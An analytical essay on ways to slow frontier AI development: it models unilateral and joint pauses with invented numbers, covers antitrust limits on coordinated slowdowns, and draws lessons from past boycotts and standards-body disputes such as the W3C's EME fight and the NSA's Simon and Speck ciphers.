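The table leaves out who is ahead and by how much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful company leads its nearest rival by six months, and whoever launches superintelligence without extra safety work runs a 40% risk of catastrophe. Each month of safety work cuts that risk by 4 percentage points if the leader does it just before launch, when it can study nearly superintelligent AI, but by 1 point if it pauses now, with weaker models to study. The rival never waits unless it agrees to pause too. If both pause for years and can check on each other, the risk is 5%.

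| What the leader does | Lead left if the rival races on | Risk in that case | Chance of the rival joining that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races, then spends its whole lead on safety | 6 months | 16% | – |
| Pauses now for 1 month | 5 months | 19% | 21% |
| Pauses now for 2 months | 4 months | 22% | 35% |
| Pauses now for 6 months | None | 34% | 62% |
| Pauses now and never resumes alone | The rival launches first | 40% | 69% |

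After a one-month pause that nobody joins, the leader has five months left to use before launch, so the risk is 40 − 1 − 20, or 19%. That is 3 points higher than if it had never paused. If the rival does join, the risk is 14 points lower than if it doesn't, so the pause is worth trying when the rival's chance of joining is above 3/14, or 21%. A leader that stops for good needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the rival will stop too, because it loses the lead if it is wrong. The table does not include the possibility that a longer pause may also persuade more people.

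A company gives up little by pausing alone when its lead is longer than it can use for safety work. If safety work before launch stopped helping after three months, a leader that raced would end with a risk of 28%, while one that paused now for three months would end with 25%, even if nobody else paused.

Stopping also gives up little safety when the lead is tiny. A company one month ahead can only cut its risk to 36% by racing, so an 11% chance that the rival joins is enough to justify even stopping for good. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the strongest AI it can control and then use its lead to work on alignment, expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic gains very little from Plan C on its own. Alexander would answer that several careful companies can use a joint lead, but on these numbers even two months only cuts the risk to 32%.

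These results assume that the rival's superintelligence would be no more dangerous than one the leader built in haste. If the rival is so careless that its risk is 60%, a company one month ahead should stop for good only if the rival has at least a 44% chance of joining it. The decision then depends on how much more dangerous the rival is, which Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is badly placed to judge.

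Verification matters most after the rival agrees to pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival secretly continues. If the leader can't tell, a joint pause carries an average risk of 15.5%, barely below the 16% from racing. If inspectors would catch the rival within a month, the leader could resume while still five months ahead, and the average risk would fall to 9.2%.

### Pausing first, or promising to

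Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause and that Alexander admitted this deep in his post. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends a limited pause, in which a frontier company would announce that it had stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. The company would move the staff to alignment and products rather than dismiss them, and would resume if its pause did not lead others to pause.

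The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and later adapt it with other companies and governments. In the six-month example, such a pause is close to the one-month or two-month pause and needs a far smaller chance of success than stopping for good. Moving staff to products would also preserve some revenue, though better products could add to the commercial race.

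Irving argues that a conditional pause can be at least as hard to obtain as an unconditional one, even though a company that promises to stop only if its rivals do gives up nothing when they refuse. To keep the promise, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing and why, which companies seldom do. Suppose Anthropic promised to stop if OpenAI did, and OpenAI then halted its large training runs but kept improving an existing model through reinforcement learning. Whether OpenAI had stopped would be a matter of opinion, and Anthropic's managers, with a launch planned, would have a strong incentive to decide that it hadn't.

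Irving's plan has a similar weakness, because once the company has paused, it must decide whether enough rivals have followed for the pause to continue. But doubt and delay prolong the pause under this plan, whereas they prolong the race under a conditional promise. A company could make either plan firmer by naming an outside judge, such as METR, and setting a date for the decision.

The AI Futures Project, whose plans Alexander simplified into A and C, proposes something similar for a country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious, and then to negotiate hard for an international slowdown. Development would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland thinks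 making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Alexander's Plan C can gain only as much time as the leaders' lead.

### How companies slowed down in 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made a full unilateral pause. OpenAI's September pause either was short or did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released less than eight weeks later. Anthropic delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety, which Zarkesh counts as a meaningful sacrifice. Neither company seems to have lost much ground, as one would expect from the first rows of the lead-time table.

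In a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give evaluators employee-like access. A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and another principle covers pacing the frontier in general.

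In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing AI progress, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it, to pausing, because a country that pauses might have to restart from a worse position. But he says nobody knows how to put pacing into practice, so supporters can claim benefits that no real mechanism would deliver. One possible mechanism, suggested by the numbers OpenAI published, is a limit on how fast perplexity losses may fall. Zarkesh notes that these losses are only a rough guide to danger, because reinforcement learning and safety filters also change what a model does. Shared tests of capability and alignment would measure the danger more directly but would be hard to run. Zarkesh also suspects that OpenAI may favour a limit that suits its own position, and expects every company to do the same. Even with outside evaluators, there would be judgement calls, so companies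 would need some trust that their rivals were keeping to the spirit of the agreement.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the association could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. That agreement harmed the public, whereas a slowdown for safety would be meant to protect it, but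 the subscribers who sued four AI companies are also complaining about an agreement to hold back research.

A company that independently decides to pause runs no such risk, but a public offer to pause if others do is less safe. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a coupon publisher, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how a price war could end if its main rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not accepted. A lawyer might therefore recommend Irving's pause over the kind of conditional promise that Alexander's side prefers.

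Companies have some lawful ways to act together. They can jointly lobby for a law. Courts also treat shared safety standards more leniently than limits on output, so an agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on how fast to train them. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though its answer would not stop private customers from suing. Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, which is roughly the legal protection that Benton wanted when he left Anthropic for METR. If Congress instead enacted Amodei's speed limit, companies would not need an agreement with their rivals, because each would be obeying the law.

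## Boycotts of companies, laboratories and research programmes

A boycott is a form of exit in which people jointly refuse to buy from an organisation, work with it or take its money until it does what they ask. Unlike people who have resigned, boycotters can offer to come back, so the target gains something by agreeing. Joining a boycott also requires less sacrifice than resigning. A professor, for example, can refuse to visit a university without losing their job. But boycotters can gradually return without anyone noticing, and the target may wait for that instead of agreeing.

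Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to these boycotts than to a joint pause by companies. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to win civil rights. In 1990 it denied that protection to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court appointments until their fees rose, because they were competitors seeking more money. Individuals who boycott an AI company over safety are closer to the first group.

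### KAIST and the weapons laboratory

In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. *The Korea Times* reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous arms. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST about the centre's work since early March. He received no answer and announced a boycott on 4 April.

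Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, promised not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its projects until the president gave assurances that KAIST's centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The 56 signatories came from 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

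Shin gave that assurance within hours, and the signatories ended the boycott on 9 April (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). The demand was easy to meet because Walsh accepted some military uses of AI, such as clearing minefields (Times Higher Education, 2018, *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*), so KAIST didn't have to close the centre or break with Hanwha. KAIST also had no substitute for the goodwill of people as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, and a UN meeting on autonomous weapons was days away.

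The value of the assurance is less clear. Taipei Times (2018) listed the work that KAIST still planned, including command systems, object tracking and navigation for large uncrewed submarines. Walsh wondered how anyone could keep meaningful control of a submarine that was out of contact underwater. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reported that KAIST had vowed to go on developing "AI weapons". The signatories had asked for a promise without inspections, so they had no way to check it. Hanwha and KAIST signed a new AI research agreement in 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. The agreement did not break the promise, but it suggests that the boycott affected KAIST's public statements more than its choice of partners.

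### The missile-defence pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". In 1985 its managers began recruiting universities and received about 3,000 inquiries. That summer four physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", the text of which the American Physical Society has published. The signers argued that taking the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme just as it was seeking more support from Congress. A remark by James Ionson, who ran the university grants, supported their argument. Science for the People, an activist magazine, reported in 1988 that he had said a named researcher at MIT gave his office "something real to sell" to Congress.

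By May 1986, 3,700 professors and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse SDI money, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* reports that 57% of professors in the 20 leading physics departments signed. Staff at government and industrial laboratories could not easily join, because for some, refusing the money would have meant resigning. More than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research.

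John Kogut, one of the four organisers, told The Christian Science Monitor in October 1986 that he hoped to slow SDI's growth so that Congress would have time to reconsider it (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*). The budget figures in Physics Today's *SDI* (January 1987) allow a rough test of whether growth slowed.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Cut by Congress |
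|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 35% |

Congress cut the 1985 request by 19%, before the pledge existed. If it had cut the 1987 request by the same share, the programme would have received about $850 million more. The pledge can't be credited with that whole difference, because Congress had other reasons to cut. The requests were growing fast, and experts doubted that anyone could write reliable software for the shield. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, adds that members were angry about the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Even with the cuts, funding more than doubled between 1985 and 1987.

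The pledge probably did little to deprive SDI of labour. Very little of the research was basic, so most of the work did not need university physicists. A spokesman said in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact", and Ionson said two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. Some academics also took the money for their own purposes. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who used it to grow semiconductor crystals.

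The boycott had a larger effect on public debate. The programme's director, General James Abrahamson, dismissed the opponents in 1985 as a few diehards, but a year later he admitted that the signatures were "having a lot of impact". Congressional aides told the magazine Science for the People that the pledge and a series of critical reports had made members doubt the programme. The magazine favoured the boycott and may have overstated its effect, but Abrahamson had no reason to do so.

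The pledge went further than most physicists' opinions. In a random survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society, 54% thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, yet 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Some signers were therefore probably refusing money for work they considered harmless, to avoid lending their names to the programme. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who shared the signers' worries about SDI, objected to the pressure the pledge put on colleagues. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, applied pressure from the other side, telling senators that he was not keen to fund researchers who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research.

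### The journal that launched anyway

In April 2018 Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that *Nature*'s publisher was about to launch. Most machine-learning research was already free to read and free to publish. The signers refused to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. About 3,000 people had signed by 15 May, according to Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?*

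The publisher's editors replied that the journal could "co-exist" with free outlets and would connect different fields, as The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018) reported. The publisher launched the journal in January 2019 despite the boycott. The commercial database LetPub lists about 152 articles a year, about 28% of them open access. A recent article receives about 21 citations a year, according to another such site, Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile*. These sites are not the best sources, but the journal is clearly well established.

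The signers needed nearly everyone to refuse, since a journal that prints 152 papers a year can do without 3,000 researchers. It could also draw authors from biology, medicine and robotics who had never heard of the petition. However, Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) quotes the signers' wider worry, that the journal would become the field's "outlet of record". That did not happen, and machine-learning researchers still publish mainly at conferences whose papers are free to read. NeurIPS, one of these conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. Researchers already favoured these conferences before the boycott, so the boycott may not be the reason the journal did not become the outlet of record.

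An earlier exit in the same field did better. In 2001 the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together and founded a free replacement, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which became one of the field's main journals. The editors gave authors another place to publish and did not need the old publisher's agreement.

### What boycotts do to sales and reputation

Studies of consumer boycotts find that the effect on sales is often small, brief or hard to detect. Many Americans called for a boycott of French wine in 2003, when France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated in *Consumer Boycotts* (2009) that the boycott reduced weekly sales by 26% at the worst point and by 13% over six months. Orley Ashenfelter, Stephen Ciccarella and Howard Shatz, in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (2007), found no effect once they allowed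 for the usual drop in sales after the winter holidays.

A boycott can also backfire. In 2020 customers vowed to stop buying Goya's beans after its chief executive praised Donald Trump. Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), found that Goya's sales instead rose by 22%, because Trump's supporters bought more, and returned to normal within three weeks. The same researchers found a lasting loss for Bud Light, which conservatives boycotted in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer. Its sales were down by about 28% over the first three months. Its drinkers gave up little by switching, because stores sold similar beers at about the same price.

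Boycotts seem to work more by damaging a company's reputation than by reducing its sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, and found in a 2008 paper that companies were more likely to concede when the press covered a boycott heavily and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. In 2011 he reported that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage. But a 1997 study by Paul Koku, Aigbe Akhigbe and Thomas Springer found that targets' share prices rose slightly on average, so the market evidence is mixed. King also took his cases from newspapers, which rarely cover boycotts that nobody joins, so the typical boycott is probably less successful than those in his sample.

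### Cancelling ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company in 2026 was QuitGPT, which asked people to delete ChatGPT. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes it as led by young people and concerned with OpenAI's power and influence. Its main complaint was about political donations. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a fund supporting Trump and another $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that opposes AI regulation.

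The organisers reported 700,000 pledges to cancel by June and later wrote that "millions" had deleted the app, but there is no independent count. The 700,000 pledges equal less than 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025. If everyone who pledged had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, a little over 1% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Most users pay nothing, so the loss was probably a small fraction of that. Anthropic risked a larger loss when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so a loss on this scale may not change a company's decision.

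King's findings suggest that the publicity had a better chance of working, particularly as OpenAI was considering going public. The publicity may have helped to stop Brockman's next gift to the pro-AI fund, but some of OpenAI's own researchers, who are much harder to replace than subscribers, had also objected.

QuitGPT's organisers believe that successful boycotts are narrow and easy to join, and the wider campaign Resist and Unsubscribe passes this view on to its supporters. The Bud Light boycott fits that description, and so does cancelling one chatbot when several others are available. The easy alternative becomes a problem if the complaint is about catastrophic risk, because someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini stops paying for Brockman's politics but starts paying another company that trains frontier models.

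In QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the organisers and more than 50 other groups have since asked politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future. Politicians are a better target than OpenAI because candidates need voters more than OpenAI needs any one subscriber, they can comply with a single public statement, and outsiders can mostly check whether they comply by looking at donation records.

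The day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a public boycott of all generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), arguing that the companies were taking irreversible risks without consent. A total boycott avoids rewarding a rival company, but it is hard to carry out. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that AI now runs inside search engines, email, banking and phones. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), Cyrus Beschloss, the head of a survey company, said that people who call themselves anti-AI still use it. Few of them are therefore likely to keep up a total boycott, even if their objection is sincere.

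Large customers have more leverage than households because they spend far more and can write conditions into a contract and enforce them. A government department or a bank could refuse to buy from any AI company that did not let outside evaluators publish their findings.

### Refusing to work for frontier companies

People who refuse jobs at frontier AI companies are mostly not yet boycotting them, although Halberstadt treats the refusals as a boycott in his case for taking alignment jobs. They act separately and have not said what would make them accept, so the companies have no demand to meet. Bengio's appeal to leave the companies is also closer to a call for resignations than to a boycott, since he offered people other work rather than terms for going back.

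| | What the target needs from the boycotters | Who could replace them | What would end the boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KAIST** | Collaboration and good standing | Almost nobody of equal standing | A public assurance |
| **Missile-defence pledge** | Prestige, and some research | Other scientists for the research, few for the prestige | The end of the programme |
| **Journal** | Papers and reviews | Authors in other fields | Free reading and publishing |
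| **QuitGPT** | Revenue and reputation | Hundreds of millions of other users | An end to the political spending |
| **Refusing frontier jobs** | Rare skills | Few people at the top, many below | Nothing agreed |

People who refuse jobs have an advantage over subscribers when their skills are scarce, as the investor model of exit and voice would predict. The size of the advantage depends on how scarce those skills are. Suppose a company wants to hire 100 researchers and 1,000 suitable people would normally accept. If 57% of them refuse, which is the share of leading physics professors who signed the missile-defence pledge, the company can still fill every post from the remaining 430. If only 120 people are suitable, the same rate of refusal leaves 52, and almost half the posts stay empty. A refusal by most new graduates could therefore do little harm to a company, while a refusal by most of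 the few people who can lead a large training run could delay its next model.

Professors and students could do what the physicists did, since they can refuse to work with a company without giving up a post. They could decline its internships, consulting and joint papers, and stop inviting its recruiters. Some would lose money or access to computing power that their universities cannot provide. Employees are in the position of the laboratory staff of 1986, who might have had to resign to keep a pledge, so petitions such as *Pacing the Frontier* suit them better. The two groups can support each other if they make the same request.

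The KAIST boycott is a good model for that request, except that it included no way to check compliance. A demand to stop building dangerous AI is too broad for one company to grant, much as the journal's publisher was never likely to give up subscriptions. The Google staff who opposed Project Maven in 2018 succeeded with a narrower demand, the end of a single contract. Academics could refuse to work with a company until it gave its outside assessors the full records of every serious incident and let them say publicly whether it had done so. The academics would then not have to rely on the company's word, whereas Walsh and his colleagues relied on Shin's.

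## Staying in or leaving a standards body

A promise like KAIST's is easier to check if people have already agreed on what keeping it involves. Standards bodies write such agreements on subjects from screw threads to how companies should manage the risks of their AI systems. A safety group that joins one can influence the text, but people from industry usually far outnumber its members, and the group may have to decide whether staying does any good.

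### How a standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, the national standards body. It develops information technology standards with the IEC in a joint committee called JTC 1. A proposal normally starts with a study period, in which experts from the member countries ask whether anyone needs it. The experts then write working drafts, and when they think the text is ready, each national body votes on it. The rules call for consensus, meaning that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. If consensus is in doubt, two-thirds of the votes cast may be enough. Many national bodies have nobody who understands a given proposal, so they abstain or approve it by default.

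The members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, are organisations rather than countries. Companies, universities and charities pay to join, and each has one vote.

A member that leaves loses its vote but is still affected by the standard. Companies can usually ignore a standard in theory, but their products have to work with other people's, and customers or laws may require them to follow it. Someone who leaves the W3C still uses browsers that follow its specifications. A bad standard is therefore a small example of Hirschman's public evils, and leaving is useful only if it changes the standard or something else outside the committee.

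### Copy protection in browsers

In 2013 the W3C took up Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for a web page to play encrypted video through copy-protection software in the browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, objected mainly because Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to get around copy protection, even for many purposes that would otherwise be lawful. A researcher who took the software apart to look for security flaws could therefore face a lawsuit.

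In its resignation letter, EFF says it had offered to drop its objection if W3C members promised to use laws like Section 1201 only in combination with some other legal claim. A film company could still sue someone who copied its films, but not someone who only bypassed the protection to test its security or to add descriptions for blind viewers. The W3C's leaders refused and instead proposed a discussion group that could not bind anyone and would report long after EME was finished.

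In July 2017 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled the objections and approved EME. EFF appealed, arguing that nobody had ever put the compromise to the members. More than 5% of them asked for a vote (Mercier, 2017), making this the first appeal against a director's decision in the consortium's history. Of more than 400 members, 108 voted for EME, 57 voted against and 20 abstained (W3C, 2017). Supporters had 65.5% of the votes for or against, just short of the two-thirds that ISO requires, but the W3C needed only a majority. It published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

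EFF's resignation did not change the standard. The main browsers already had EME, and formal approval would make little commercial difference, according to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*. Winning the vote would not have taken EME out of the browsers. EFF needed a promise from the other members but had little to bargain with. The W3C depended on Google, Microsoft and Apple to put its standards into their browsers, so losing them would have hurt it far more than losing one non-profit. EFF wrote that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea but voted as their employers wished.

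EFF promised to keep fighting in the courts, and in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected its challenge to Section 1201. EFF had also warned that EME would help established companies keep out newcomers, and there is some evidence for this. In 2019 Samuel Maddock, who was developing an open-source browser, reported that Google had refused him a licence for its copy-protection component, so his browser could not play video that depended on it.

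In the W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, wrote that the critics had improved the standard's security, privacy and accessibility, even though they did not get the promise they wanted. He was defending his own organisation, but the claim is plausible because the final text has separate sections on security and privacy requirements. The critics won those improvements while they were still members. EFF probably lost little on copy protection by leaving after the vote, but it also gave up its vote on the W3C's later work.

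### Blocking the NSA's ciphers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the American government's communications and intercepts other people's. In 2013 it published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. The following year the American delegation proposed adding them to ISO's standard for lightweight encryption.

Many of the experts on the ISO committee distrusted the NSA because of Dual EC, an earlier NSA design that generates the random numbers used to make encryption keys. Anyone who knows the secret relationship between two constants in Dual EC can predict later numbers from a short stretch of output, and so read messages that depend on them. ISO made it a standard in November 2005 (Ashur and Luykx, *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*). Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 convinced most cryptographers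 that the weakness was deliberate. Experts who objected to the new ciphers recall an American delegate, who had also worked on Dual EC, telling a 2015 meeting that the NSA had apologised and it was time to move on.

The NSA had a procedural advantage because two of its employees, who had helped design the ciphers, became the project's editors and so were in charge of the drafts and replies to comments. In the first study period, Germany and Norway opposed the ciphers, while Russia and the United States supported them. The next call for comments no longer included the question of whether ISO should adopt the ciphers, and the editors later told objectors that the decision had already been made.

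The experts also had technical objections. Cipher designers usually publish the attacks they tried and explain why they think the cipher resists them. The NSA did not do so until 2017, and its paper mostly cited other people's research. Simon and Speck repeat a simple scrambling step for a fixed number of rounds, and a cipher's security margin is the share of those rounds that the best known attack cannot break. The NSA put the margin above 25% for every version. Using the NSA's own statements, the experts found no more than about 18% for any version of Speck, and 12.5% for one version of Simon. The NSA replied that the experts had read a deliberately cautious estimate as an exact figure.

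At a meeting in October 2017, the editors refused to say whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks on the ciphers. The agency has said elsewhere that it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit them. After Dual EC, the objectors were unwilling to take its word.

The national bodies voted three times. The last column shows what the share in favour would have been if one objecting country had left the committee.

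| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour | With one objector fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% | 68.2% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% | 66.7% |

The proposal fell short of two-thirds in the first and last ballots, but would have reached it each time if a single objector had left. Since 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, an expert who persuaded one undecided country to vote could have had as much effect. The second ballot reached two-thirds, but the committee decided that serious opposition remained and called another. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four to continue, and four abstained. ISO's parent committee then confirmed the cancellation.

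By staying, the objectors had also forced the NSA to publish its paper and withdraw all the smaller versions of the ciphers. But Electronics For You's *NSA's Latest IoT Encryption System Blocked by ISO* reports that the NSA attacked the reputations of experts who advised against approval.

The victory was also incomplete. The lightweight standard now specifies three other ciphers, according to StandICT.eu's *Information security — Lightweight cryptography*. But NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that ISO published two standards in November 2018 that use Simon and Speck in radio tags. A different committee wrote those, so objectors who want to keep something out of ISO altogether have to watch more than one committee.

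Blocking suited these objectors because ISO already had other lightweight ciphers, so they were content with no new standard. A group that wants a strict standard where none exists gains much less from the power to block.

### The browser makers' rival group

In June 2004 the W3C held a workshop on the future of web applications. Many members wanted to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with new formats. The browser makers Opera and Mozilla wanted to extend HTML so that existing pages would keep working, but they lost the vote 14 to 8. W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* quotes Ian Hickson, then at Opera, who wrote that the browser makers at the meeting had all favoured ideas like this but were easily outnumbered.

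Within days Hickson announced a new group, the Web Hypertext Applications Technology Working Group, or WHATWG. Its *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004) described a loose collaboration, open to anyone through a public mailing list, that intended to submit its results to a standards organisation later.

When Lawson (2009) interviewed him, Hickson explained the group's strength by saying that browser makers have "the ultimate veto", because a specification they don't follow is "nothing but a work of fiction". Hickson (2009) added in an email that no standards body had granted them this veto, and that it would exist whatever the official rules were. His example was XHTML2, the W3C's intended successor to HTML. Its writers had not considered whether browser makers would adopt it, and the browser makers ignored it.

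The founders had only part of this power at first. Microsoft, which was not one of them, had more than 90% of the browser market in 2004 with Internet Explorer. But the founders could try out their ideas in their own browsers, and because they were extending HTML, website owners didn't have to rebuild anything. Their influence grew as people switched to Firefox, Safari and later Chrome.

The browser makers also kept their seats in the W3C. When the W3C decided to take up HTML again, Apple's Safari team asked Apple's representative to vote for the new working group and to request changes to its charter, as WebKit's *HTML Standards Process Returning from the Grave* describes. The browser makers could therefore argue inside the W3C while a rival group made them less dependent on it.

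For some years the W3C and WHATWG both published versions of HTML. In April 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, by then the members of WHATWG, opposed the W3C's plan to approve a new version of the DOM, the standard that lets programs read and change a web page. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but the new version went no further, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*. In May 2019 the two organisations signed an agreement, whose terms the W3C published, that WHATWG would maintain the HTML and DOM standards. The W3C stopped publishing its own versions, but it can raise issues and endorse WHATWG's drafts.

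Four companies thus gained control of a standard on which hundreds of organisations used to vote. EFF could not have done the same, because no major browser maker would have adopted a version of HTML without copy protection. Frontier AI companies are in a similar position to the browser makers, because a safety standard that none of them follows has little effect unless a law requires it. A rival standard from safety groups would need at least one of them to adopt it, as Anthropic did with the evaluators' idea of a scaling policy. States that set up rival forums for treaty talks likewise depend on whether the countries with the most advanced technology join.

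### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, brings companies and non-profits together to agree on good practice, but its recommendations are not binding. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined in 2019. It said then that ethical principles could be only a first step towards binding rules (Access Now, *Artificial intelligence*), so it had modest expectations from the start.

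Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter, it wrote that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had seen no sign of the partnership changing member companies' attitudes or getting them to consult civil society regularly. The members disagreed so widely that their joint publications were no use to Access Now, which wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar mass surveillance.

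In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), the partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it had been running programmes for only two years, that changing an industry takes time, and that companies had already made some small changes because of the partnership. She declined to name most of the companies. The partnership had published material to inform the debate on facial recognition but had taken no position on it, and two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology.

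The resignation had no visible effect on the partnership. The partnership did not adopt a ban, and it reported 126 partner organisations in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI*. But Access Now gave up very little, because it had no binding vote to lose, and it could put the time into campaigning for legislation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, though many other groups also campaigned for this. Groups could campaign without leaving, as the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF did when they supported bans while still members in 2020.

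### Who writes the AI standards

Two committees write most of the formal standards for AI. The international one, SC 42, is part of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and the IEC. The cipher committee is too, so the same voting rules apply. SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, on how an organisation should manage its use of AI. Each national body chooses its own delegates, and companies can more easily afford to send people to meetings around the world.

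The European committee, JTC 21, has more direct legal influence. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards for the AI Act. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* explains that companies can follow these "harmonised" standards to show that they comply with the law and so gain access to the EU market.

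*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a count of JTC 21's members by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of the 143 members, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 23 people came from universities and 13 from civil society. National bodies cast the formal votes, so these shares matter most in the drafting, where members settle the details. The EU pays for a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests to take part, but they can only comment. Other groups must join through a national body, which may charge a fee. A few well-prepared experts can stop a text, as the cipher dispute showed, but writing a strict one takes people who can attend for years.

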